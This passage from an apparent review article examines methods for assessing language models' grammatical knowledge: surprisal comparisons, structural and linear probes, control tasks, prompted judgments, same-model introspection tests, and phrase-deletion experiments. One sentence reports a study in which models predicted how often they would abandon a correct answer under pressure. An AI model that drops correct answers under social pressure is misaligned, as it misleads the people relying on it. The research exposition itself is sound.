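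They therefore compared ungrammatical sentences with sentences that were odd in other ways. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four variants of each. They then measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal under eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Change | Example | Predicted rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common wording | cold beer | Smallest | No significant rise in any model |
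| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | Low | Not significantly different from ungrammatical in seven models, higher in one |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops | Medium | Higher than ungrammatical in all eight |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | Highest | Higher than less common wording in all eight |

Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammatical sentences don't produce a distinctive pattern of surprisal, and that researchers can't infer a model's grammatical knowledge from probability differences alone. They do accept that the models distinguished well-formed from ill-formed sentences to a good degree.

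The theory of messages and errors accounts for much of this. "A glass of cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that almost nobody wants to convey, while "a glass of water cold" expresses a common message with one error. The theory does not predict which phrase will be less probable, so the results do not contradict it. The experiment also tested only one kind of error, swapping the last two words, which leaves all the likely words in the sentence. A different error might have produced a larger rise.

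Part of the criticism still holds. Minimal pairs can show that a model disfavours a particular error if a linguist has already identified the error and chosen two sentences that convey the same message, but they can't show that the model treats "water cold" as a different kind of fault from "cold laptops". A model could have learned that both are rare without representing grammaticality separately from rarity. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out whether it represents the two separately.

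### Trees in the activations

The best-known early evidence of this kind concerns whole syntax trees. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe and tried it on ELMo and BERT, two early language models.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation for a wider audience, describes the probe's transformation as a matrix B, a grid of numbers applied to the activations h of each word. Training adjusts B until, for every pair of words i and j in a treebank, as nearly as possible:

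‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Hewitt and Manning's probe measures the squared distance between transformed activations. According to the website Oliver's Notes, it recovered 79.8% of the links in Penn Treebank test sentences from one version of BERT and 82.5% from a larger one, ignoring the direction of each link. Hewitt and Manning found no such trees in their baselines, which included representations that ignore a word's context, so the probe did not build the trees from the words alone.

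*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) extended earlier probes to recover the direction and label of each relation, and tested 13 languages. Its probe averaged 67 UAS and 60 LAS with 127,000 trained parameters. A full parser that trained 183 million parameters, including the language model's, averaged 91 and 88. The probe's scores are impressive for its size, but the activations either lack much of the tree or hold it in a form that such a simple probe cannot read.

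Diego-Simón and colleagues located many of the errors by training probes on BERT and on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 2 models, then testing them on constructed sentences. Putting a few adverbs between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. At a depth of ten links in natural sentences, the probes did little better than the raw activations. They even made errors on "The keys to the cabinet are big", where they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes were at least not measuring string probability.

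The researchers offer several explanations. The probe may favour short links because most links in the training treebank join neighbouring words. The model may also encode trees in a way that no single matrix can extract, or it may not encode them fully. Only incomplete encoding would be a fault in the model's knowledge. A failed probe, like a failed prompt, is ambiguous because the information may be present in a form that the method can't reach.

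### Grammaticality apart from probability

The strongest case for checking prompted answers against a model's activations comes from two 2026 studies of grammaticality. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary sentences and damaged copies of them, then tested it on six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. CoLA and SyntaxGym are used here as sets of single sentences labeled for acceptability.

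| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, unpaired (AUC) | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe had its largest advantage on unpaired sentences, where string probabilities are weakest. BLiMP tests subtler faults, such as "The cats licked itself", than those in the damaged copies, so the probe can't have succeeded just by memorising its training set. It did worse than string probabilities at separating plausible from implausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as we would hope from a measure of grammar. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47).

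However, string probabilities were more accurate on English pairs involving ellipsis (omitted words) in all six models, and on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

Wang and colleagues also compared the probe with few-shot prompting for acceptability judgments. The probe was more accurate on every dataset and in every model. This is the most direct evidence here that activations can contain information that prompted judgments do not reflect, but the probe had a large advantage because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the prompt contained only a few. The two smallest models may also have been too weak to learn from demonstrations at all. All the models were base models, so the result provides little evidence about current chat models.

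In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim used a simpler probe on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

The probe used a vector θ calculated from examples in linguistics publications. It classified a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x was positive, where x is the sentence's activations after centring on zero. The probe has little capacity to learn a task by itself, because nothing adjusts θ to improve its score. It was tested on BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences, and a set counted as a success if the probe beat one made from shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model to 94.0% in the 14-billion-parameter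 Qwen3.

Several controls support their interpretation:

- The signal appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, and was absent at the word before it.
- To separate grammar from probability, they built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should have failed, but the largest fall in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 points.
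- Probes built on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones.
- Grammar probes did respond to some other properties, such as plausibility or truth, but succeeded on only 11.2% of those tests, against 55.9% when tested on other kinds of grammatical error. Removing the shared component barely affected their performance on grammar.

This is good evidence that larger models represent grammaticality separately from probability and general oddness, which surprisal could not show. But the probe is not reliable for judging individual sentences, since even the successful English probes in the five best models averaged only 66.6% accuracy. When Li and Kim compared sentences in pairs, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than string probability to 6.9 points better, and it did better in larger models. They recommend using the two measures together.

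### What a probe learns for itself

Blevins's objection to probes, that some of the grammar they measure may come from their labelled examples, is an old one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. In a control task for tagging, each word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A language model has no reason to encode these tags, so the probe must learn them itself. They defined a probe's selectivity as:

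selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the probe relies on information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes tagged about as accurately as more complex ones and were more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to the objection that a probe may learn the task itself.

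Control tasks are an imperfect check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. The ideal program for the control task therefore memorises a list, which bears little resemblance to learning to tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations, because accuracy alone does not show how much work the probe had to do.

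### Replacing the probe with a prompt

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to avoid the problem by having the model itself give the answer. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and left those parameters unchanged. To get a part of speech, they gave the model a sentence, a separator and the word to be tagged, and read its next prediction as the tag. Prompts in ordinary words worked poorly, so the researchers put a prefix of 20 or 200 artificial tokens before the sentence. Each token is a set of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word, and training adjusted these numbers so that the model would produce the right labels.

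They compared the prefix with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. The copy contains no information about English, so any success on it must come from the examples used to train the prefix or probe. The table shows accuracy for the prefix and for the more powerful of their two probes, a small neural network.

| Task | Prefix, GPT-2 | Prefix, random copy | Probe, GPT-2 | Probe, random copy | Most common label |
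|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Phrases | 86.7 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Named entities | 93.8 | 15.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Roles (who did what) | 85.5 | 33.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Coreference (same referent or not) | 90.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

The prefix did better than the probe on GPT-2, but on a copy with random weights it did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns much less by itself than the probe does, and that GPT-2 encodes these linguistic properties.

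Their control task suggested the opposite. With random tags, the prefix still reached 74.5% accuracy on GPT-2, so its selectivity was only 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the neural probe and 40.8 for a linear one. On the random copy, however, the prefix's accuracy with random tags fell to 7.7%. If accuracy on a control task depended only on the probe, changing the model should not have made such a large difference. Control tasks therefore partly measure how useful the model's activations are for memorising words.

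The random copy may not be a fair test either. A prefix works by steering the model's computations, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random model could prevent the prefix from learning. The prefix might still learn a lot when attached to a working model. They acknowledge that it has trained parameters and could learn some of the task, and it had 116,000 training examples. The experiment still bears on how to interpret failed prompts, because GPT-2 performed badly when given instructions in words but reached 94% accuracy with the same parameters and a trained prefix.

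### Deciding which measure to trust

Currently, well-matched minimal pairs are the better check on whether a model follows a particular rule, while probes give better evidence that it distinguishes ungrammatical sentences from those that are odd for other reasons. Neither method is accurate enough to justify rejecting a prompted answer about a single sentence.

A fairer comparison would apply all three methods to the same sentences and the same models, including instruction-tuned ones, and give the prompt and the probe the same number of examples. It would show which method distinguishes the sentences best, but not whether the model uses the information that a probe finds.

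Researchers could test whether prompted judgments depend on the information a probe detects by changing the model's activations. They could give a model "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", shift its activations along Li and Kim's direction towards the grammatical side, and ask whether the sentence is grammatical. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes", and shifts of the same size in other directions had no such effect, prompted judgments would probably depend on that information. If the answer did not change, the model might be using something else, such as grammar rules described in its training data. Li and Kim leave the causal connection between their direction and the model's representation of sentence structure to future work.

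Researchers could also train a model on an invented language and leave out every example that bears on one of its rules. The model would then have no chance to learn that rule, so a trustworthy measure should detect the rules that the training text illustrates but not the missing one. If a probe detected the missing rule, it must have learned the rule from its own training examples.

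## Whether a model's answers report its own knowledge

A language model may answer a grammar question using what it has read about grammar rather than whatever makes it write "The keys to the cabinet are" instead of "The keys to the cabinet is". Grammar books explain agreement, and linguists have used this sentence as an example. Both sources lead to "are", so accuracy cannot show which one the model used. An answer drawn from text about grammar may be correct about English but reveal little about how the model writes.

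Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, devised a test for introspection, by which they mean a model's access to its own state. The test does not depend on whether the model's answers are right. Models differ slightly in how strongly they prefer one sentence to another. If model A can introspect, its answers should reflect these differences and predict its own probabilities better than they predict model B's, even when B is almost identical.

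### The same-model test

For each minimal pair, the researchers calculated two differences, much as Hu and Levy had. The measured preference is how strongly a model's probabilities favour the grammatical sentence, and the prompted preference is how strongly its answers favour it, averaged over both orders of the sentences. For every combination of two models A and B, including each model with itself, the researchers then correlated A's prompted preferences with B's measured ones.

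A higher correlation within a model than between models would not be enough to show introspection. A model's answers may fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's just because the two models were trained on different text and differ in many ways. The researchers therefore had to control for similarity, which they measured in two ways. The first ranked a model as closest to itself, then to a version trained with a different random seed, then to its own base or instruction-tuned counterpart, then to other models in its family, and finally to all other models. The second was the correlation between the two models' measured preferences, which involves no prompting.

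They combined these in a regression:

correlation of A's answers with B's probabilities = a + b × (correlation of A's and B's probabilities) + adjustment for the relationship

The adjustment is zero when A and B are the same model. If models introspect, it should be negative for every other relationship between A and B, because A would predict itself better than its similarity to itself can explain. Song and colleagues call this extra advantage a same-model effect.

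| Model B | Similarity to A | Correlation without introspection | Correlation with introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A with a different seed | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A itself | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the third column, A predicts itself better than it predicts the unrelated model, but only by as much as we would expect from the similarity. Each extra 0.1 of similarity adds 0.01 to the score. In the last column, the same trend would give A a score of 0.20 for predicting itself, so the remaining 0.10 is the same-model effect.

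### Results on grammar and word prediction

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Of their eight prompts, five showed both sentences and three asked about one sentence at a time. Some asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable. Others asked about the model itself, namely which sentence it was more likely to produce.

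The models were accurate with both methods, so they could evidently understand the prompts. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.25, which is low. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 86.5%. Each method would then be right on about two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

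For the test of introspection, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right reveal little about what is particular to one model. On these pairs, no correlation between answers and probabilities exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models predicted each other better the more similar they were, so the answers contained real information about language. But there was no same-model effect. The adjustments for seed variants and for base and tuned counterparts were close to zero, and those for more distant models were positive, at about 0.05.

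Grammar might be an unusually hard subject for introspection, so the researchers repeated the test with word prediction. A model had to choose between two possible last words for a text. They built four sets of 1,000 items:

- sentences from Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training
- news sentences from October 2024, which they probably had not
- nonsense made by replacing every word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech
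- random sequences of words

The nonsense and random sets have no correct answers, so a model's answers and probabilities can't agree on them merely because both are correct. These sets also showed no same-model effect.

The OLMo models provide the closest comparison because they include versions trained on the same data in a different order. The table shows how well the answers of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo models predicted the probabilities of the other OLMo models, and how much better or worse those answers predicted the answering model's own probabilities.

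| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Difference for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. However, nearly identical models make a poor test of weak introspection. Suppose A's answers came from its own probabilities, but with so much noise that the correlation was only 0.15. If B's measured preferences correlated with A's at 0.98, and the noise was unrelated to B, A's answers would correlate with B's probabilities at 0.15 × 0.98, or 0.147. A difference of 0.003 would be almost impossible to detect. If B's preferences correlated with A's at only 0.60, the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities would be 0.09. This correlation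 would fall in proportion to the similarity between the models, so the regression would find no same-model effect even though A was introspecting.

The positive adjustments are therefore better evidence against introspection than the missing same-model effect. If A's answers came only from its own probabilities, distant models should score no higher than their similarity to A predicts. They scored higher, as we would expect if A's answers came mainly from knowledge that all the models share. But when Song and colleagues limited the analysis to models with at least 70 billion parameters, the adjustments were significant only for Wikipedia. The case against introspection is therefore weakest for the largest models, which are also the best at answering.

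The test also assumes that string probabilities accurately reflect what a model knows. If a model's answers drew instead on the information that Wang and colleagues' probe detects, they could reflect the model's own knowledge without predicting its string probabilities. Nobody seems to have run the same-model test with a probe in place of string probabilities.

### The reversal with size

Song and colleagues also found that the better method depends on the size of the model. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged the minimal pairs more accurately when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger models did better when prompted. The coefficients of their regression imply roughly these accuracies:

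| Parameters | Probabilities (%) | Prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84 | 76 |
| 7 billion | 85 | 83 |
| 70 billion | 85 | 89 |
| 405 billion | 86 | 93 |

These fitted curves cross at about 14 billion parameters, so 70 billion is not a precise turning point. Accuracy measured from probabilities hardly changes with model size, so nearly all of the reversal comes from larger models giving more accurate answers.

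Hu and Frank's account of task demands explains why the gap closes, since a larger model has less trouble with the question. But it can't explain why prompting overtakes measuring string probabilities. If prompts only made the same knowledge harder to report, removing that difficulty would make the two methods equal. Either string probabilities miss some of what the model knows or the answers draw on something extra, and both are likely. A sentence's probability also depends on its message and wording, so probabilities will rank some pairs wrongly whatever the model knows about grammar. And larger models have probably absorbed more of what linguists have written about English, which would help them match an answer key that linguists wrote.

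Newer results suggest that the type of model matters as much as its size. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compares the methods on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test agreement, so the results may not apply to other kinds of grammar. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model tested from each of six families, with every language weighted equally.

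| Model | Base, probabilities (%) | Tuned, probabilities (%) | Tuned, prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.9 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya, 3.35 billion | 76.7 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 80.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 83.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 85.6 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Within the Gemma 3 family, the advantage of probabilities over prompting shrank as models got larger, as expected. In the seven languages with the most text online, it fell from 22.8 points in the smallest tuned model to 3.8 in the largest. But the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models in the table are all about the same size, and their gaps range from 9.5 points in favour of probabilities to 6.2 in favour of prompting.

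Gemma 4 appears to show the same reversal at well under 70 billion parameters, but for a different reason. Tuning lowered the accuracy of its string probabilities by 9.5 points and did not improve its prompted accuracy, which was 84.4% for the base model and slightly lower for the tuned one. After tuning, for example, the model gave a sentence beginning "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the correct version. Its prompted answers were almost as good as before, so tuning probably made the probabilities a worse guide to its knowledge of agreement rather than removing much of that knowledge. Chen and Jumelet also scored the tuned models' sentences inside a chat layout, where an isolated sentence is unusual, and this may explain part of the fall.

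In the 36 languages with the least text online, Gemma 3's gap stayed small at every size because the models' probabilities were often close to chance, which left little knowledge to report, and not because the models could report what they knew. Putting a short statement before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, made the probabilities more accurate, and generally helped most in these 36 languages. Even measured probabilities can therefore understate what a model knows when nothing in the text indicates which language to expect.

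Model size is an even less reliable guide outside grammar. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the advantage of prompting appeared even in a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and larger Qwen2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

These findings change part of Hu and Levy's advice from 2023. Probabilities still generally reveal more grammatical knowledge than prompts in small models and in most base models, but this can no longer be assumed for large instruction-tuned models. Researchers studying these models should use both methods and also measure the base version's probabilities if the developer has released it. The other part of the advice, that a prompted answer cannot substitute for a probability, has held up well. In the study by Song and colleagues, the largest models were the most accurate when prompted, but their answers still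 matched their own probabilities poorly.

### Models that learn to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for introspection is in *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. Without training, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

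Song and colleagues object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so Llama's advantage may come from its similarity to itself. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between models, but it applies less well to another experiment by Binder and colleagues, which compared two closely related versions of GPT-4o. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. The extra training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

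Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second character. This would explain why their models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also suggests that grammar questions are hard, because to report which of two sentences it is more likely to produce, a model would have to work out the probability of each whole sentence and compare them, which is much more than predicting one word.

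Training might teach a model to report its own probabilities. *RankAlign* (2025) trains a model so that its yes-or-no judgments rank answers in the same order as the probabilities it gives those answers when generating text. Researchers could apply this method to sentences and get closer agreement between a model's judgments and its probabilities. They would then need the same-model test to find out whether the model had gained access to its own probabilities or had only learned which sentences similar models tend to give high probability.

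Including a near-identical model in the comparison can change the conclusion about whether a model has self-knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what individual features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. On features left out of training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1, so the advantage over Qwen on this measure was shared by the Llama models rather than specific to the one being described.

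Two recent positive results lack this control. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training generally predicted their own words and choices better than other models did (p = 0.021), but did not adjust for how similar the models were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. It used only other models from different families, the comparison most likely to favour the model's own explanations.

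Stronger models have also produced negative results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. The predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well, with an advantage of 0.02 for the model's own. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT and Gemini models whether their temperature setting was high or low. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

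None of these studies tested grammar, but their findings are similar to those of the study of minimal pairs. Models answer questions about themselves largely from general knowledge of what language models do, just as they seem to answer questions about sentences from general knowledge of English.

In another kind of experiment, which does not compare models, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have a limited form of introspective awareness. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on open models and found that the models could often detect a change without being able to identify the concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".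 This ability would be of little use to a linguist, who needs to know whether a sentence is ungrammatical, not just that something about it is unusual.

### Evidence that would settle the question

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own. Linguists don't need the second condition, as long as a model's answers about grammar depend on the same knowledge as its writing.

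Most grammar questions cannot meet the first condition, because whether a sentence is grammatical depends only on the sentence and the language. Anyone who knows English can answer without access to the model, so correct answers cannot show that a model is reporting its own preferences. The useful cases are those where the model's preferences are unusual or wrong.

Researchers could create such cases by combining Binder and colleagues' methods with those of Song and colleagues. They could train one of two copies of a model on text in which verbs agree with the nearest noun, until it is more likely to write "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" than the same sentence with "are". The text would contain no questions or discussion of grammar. They would then ask both copies which verb is grammatical in that sentence and which one they are more likely to write. If the changed copy relied on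 what it had read about English, it would probably answer "are" to both questions. If it had access to its own preferences, it should answer "is" to the second. Repeating this with other constructions would give a set of models that are nearly identical except for known differences in grammar. Those differences could be large enough to reveal weak introspection, which the OLMo comparison could not detect.

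Even if the answers changed, the training might have affected the model's writing and its answers separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behaviour alone often cannot establish introspection, and looks for a computation that contributes to both a decision and the report about it. In this experiment, researchers could find the parts of the changed copy that make it write "is" and switch them off. If the copy went back to writing "are" but still reported that it preferred "is", its answer did not depend on the knowledge it used when writing.

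## Whether models recover structure or repeat annotated text

Blevins and colleagues' experiments with changed labels could not fully exclude the influence of the treebanks in GPT-NeoX's training data. A model that analyses a sentence correctly might have seen that sentence with its tree, seen the same words labelled in other sentences, or learned a textbook's rules well enough to apply them to new sentences. Testing on new sentences rules out only the first possibility. Researchers have therefore tried hiding the grammar in tasks that look unrelated to it, and using invented or disguised languages.

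### A task that never mentions grammar

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, asked whether people and models treat phrases as units when nothing in the task refers to phrases. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version in September 2025. The prompt begins, "John developed a very special way of speaking," and gives one demonstration, in which John says "she had" instead of "She had an idea". The person or model then has to guess how John would say another sentence, such as "We put some orders together". The prompt does not mention that John leaves words out.

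Many rules fit one demonstration. John might drop the last two words, everything after the verb, or a noun phrase. If the answer is "We put together", the missing words are "some orders", which is a phrase. If the answer is "We put some", the missing words are "orders together", which is not. The researchers' main measure was how often the missing words formed a complete phrase, or constituent, in the treebank's analysis:

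constituent rate = number of answers that remove a complete phrase ÷ number of tests

John's sentences are mostly ungrammatical, so a model cannot do well just by writing likely text. A model may have read about the tests linguists use to identify phrases, such as replacing "The keys to the cabinet" with "they", but this task differs from those tests.

To find the chance level, Liu and colleagues removed a random run of neighbouring words from each test sentence, calculated the constituent rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The "keys" sentence, for example, contains 35 runs of neighbouring words, excluding single words and the whole sentence. Seven of these are phrases, so random deletion would remove a phrase from this sentence 20% of the time.

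Most of the sentences came from the Penn Treebank and its Chinese counterpart. In the main experiments, about 30 people per language took 24 tests each, and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) took 7,200 tests per language. Another experiment used matched sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages. The table combines the preprint's results for the matched sentences with the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025) figures for treebank sentences.

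| Test sentences | Phrase removed in the demonstration | ChatGPT, English (%) | ChatGPT, Chinese (%) | People, English (%) | People, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | Noun phrase | 61.8 | 47.3 | often below 75 | often below 75 |
| Treebank | Any phrase | 55.0 | 47.9 | often below 75 | often below 75 |
| Matched | Noun phrase | 87 | 43 | 93 | 97 |

All of these rates were above chance. Native speakers of Chinese read the matched English sentences. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave results broadly similar to ChatGPT's when any phrase could be removed.

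People seldom broke up phrases, even on the harder treebank sentences. When the demonstration removed a noun phrase, they deleted several words that did not form a phrase in only 7.3% of tests. In another 17.2%, they added words, reordered them or left the sentence unchanged. ChatGPT also seemed to perform a different task at times. When an English demonstration removed a prepositional phrase from inside a noun phrase, its constituent rate fell below 30%, and it often removed several separate pieces of the sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have interpreted the task as shortening the sentence.

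Deletions also differed between the two languages. In "His father died of a heart attack", someone copying John could remove the noun phrase "a heart attack" or the longer phrase "of a heart attack", which follows the verb. Both people and ChatGPT preferred to remove the longer phrase in English but only the noun phrase in Chinese. Native speakers of Chinese switched to the English preference when they took the test in English. The difference also appeared in the matched sentences, so a rule based only on word positions can't explain it.

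Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the deletion task to test whether information about individual words and their positions was enough. The LSTM received a ready-made vector for each word but had not been trained on running text. After one demonstration, it did little better than chance. When the demonstrations removed noun phrases, it needed about 50 of them to match people and ChatGPT. When they removed any kind of phrase, it needed about 10 in English, but in Chinese it still did not match people after 700.

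The comparison with the LSTM shows that one demonstration is too little to teach the task from scratch. It is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT had already learned, since ChatGPT had trained on a vast amount of text and the LSTM on none. A referee suggested GPT-2 as a better baseline, and the published version replaced the LSTM with a GPT-2 network, but this network was also untrained, so the comparison has the same weakness.

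The chance level is also fairly easy to beat in English, where many phrases run to the end of the sentence, so someone who always deleted the last few words would often remove a phrase by accident. Of the seven runs of two to eight words that end the "keys" sentence, three (43%) are phrases, more than twice the rate for random runs. The supplement to the published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* (2025), partly answers this objection. Real deletions differed from random ones more clearly in whether the missing words formed a phrase than in the number of missing words or their position.

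### From deletions to a tree

A single answer reveals at most one phrase. To recover a whole tree, Liu and colleagues paired the same test sentence with many demonstrations, which led to different deletions. They illustrate the method with "John found the cat" and invented results from 1,000 tests.

| Words removed | Number of tests | Phrase in [John [found [the cat]]]? | Phrase in [[John found] [the cat]]? |
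|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 530 | Yes | Yes |
| found the cat | 440 | Yes | No |
| John found | 30 | No | Yes |
| Share of deletions the tree accounts for | | 97% | 56% |

The left-hand tree accounts for more of the deletions, so it is the better reconstruction. For longer sentences, a standard parsing algorithm called CKY searches all trees in which every phrase splits into two parts and finds the one that accounts for the most deletions.

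The researchers did this with ChatGPT for 60 sentences per language, using 354 demonstrations in English and 833 in Chinese. With human participants, they used 12 of these sentences and 100 demonstrations. The best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions and resembled the treebank's trees more closely than trees built from random deletions did. In a 2025 conference abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the rebuilt trees as "partly consistent" with linguists' trees.

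The algorithm always produces a tree by combining hundreds of separate answers, so its output doesn't show that ChatGPT represented the whole tree at once. ChatGPT could have treated "the cat" as a unit in one test and "found the cat" as a unit in another without connecting them. A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) made a similar objection and added that phrases also tend to be units of meaning, made of words that often occur together. A model could pick out such chunks without representing how they nest.

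Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support to this doubt. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the rat has the scar, so "the rat with a scar" is a phrase. In "The guy caught the rat with a trap", the sensible reading is that the guy used the trap, so "the rat with a trap" is not a phrase. If ChatGPT's deletions followed the tree for the sensible reading, it should have removed strings like "the rat with a trap" less often than strings like "the rat with a scar". It removed them more often, by a small but significant margin, which also counts against the idea that it was simply removing units of meaning. Native English speakers showed no significant difference, so the task seems to miss part of the structure even in people who surely understood the sentences.

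### Phrases from word counts

Mark Liberman, a linguist, was not surprised by the results. In *Latent trees* (Language Log, 2025), he argues that if people build sentences out of phrases, the phrases will show up in the statistics of which words follow which. He illustrates this with counts from Medline, a collection of medical text with about a billion words. Algorithms have used this pattern for about 70 years.

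| Expression | First two words together | Last two words together | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| sickle cell anemia | 10,561 | 2,422 | [sickle cell] anemia |
| rat bile duct | 203 | 22,366 | rat [bile duct] |
| giant cell tumour | 7,272 | 1,345 | [giant cell] tumour |
| monkey temporal lobe | 16 | 10,154 | monkey [temporal lobe] |

A program that groups the more frequent pair first gets all four right, without any annotated text.

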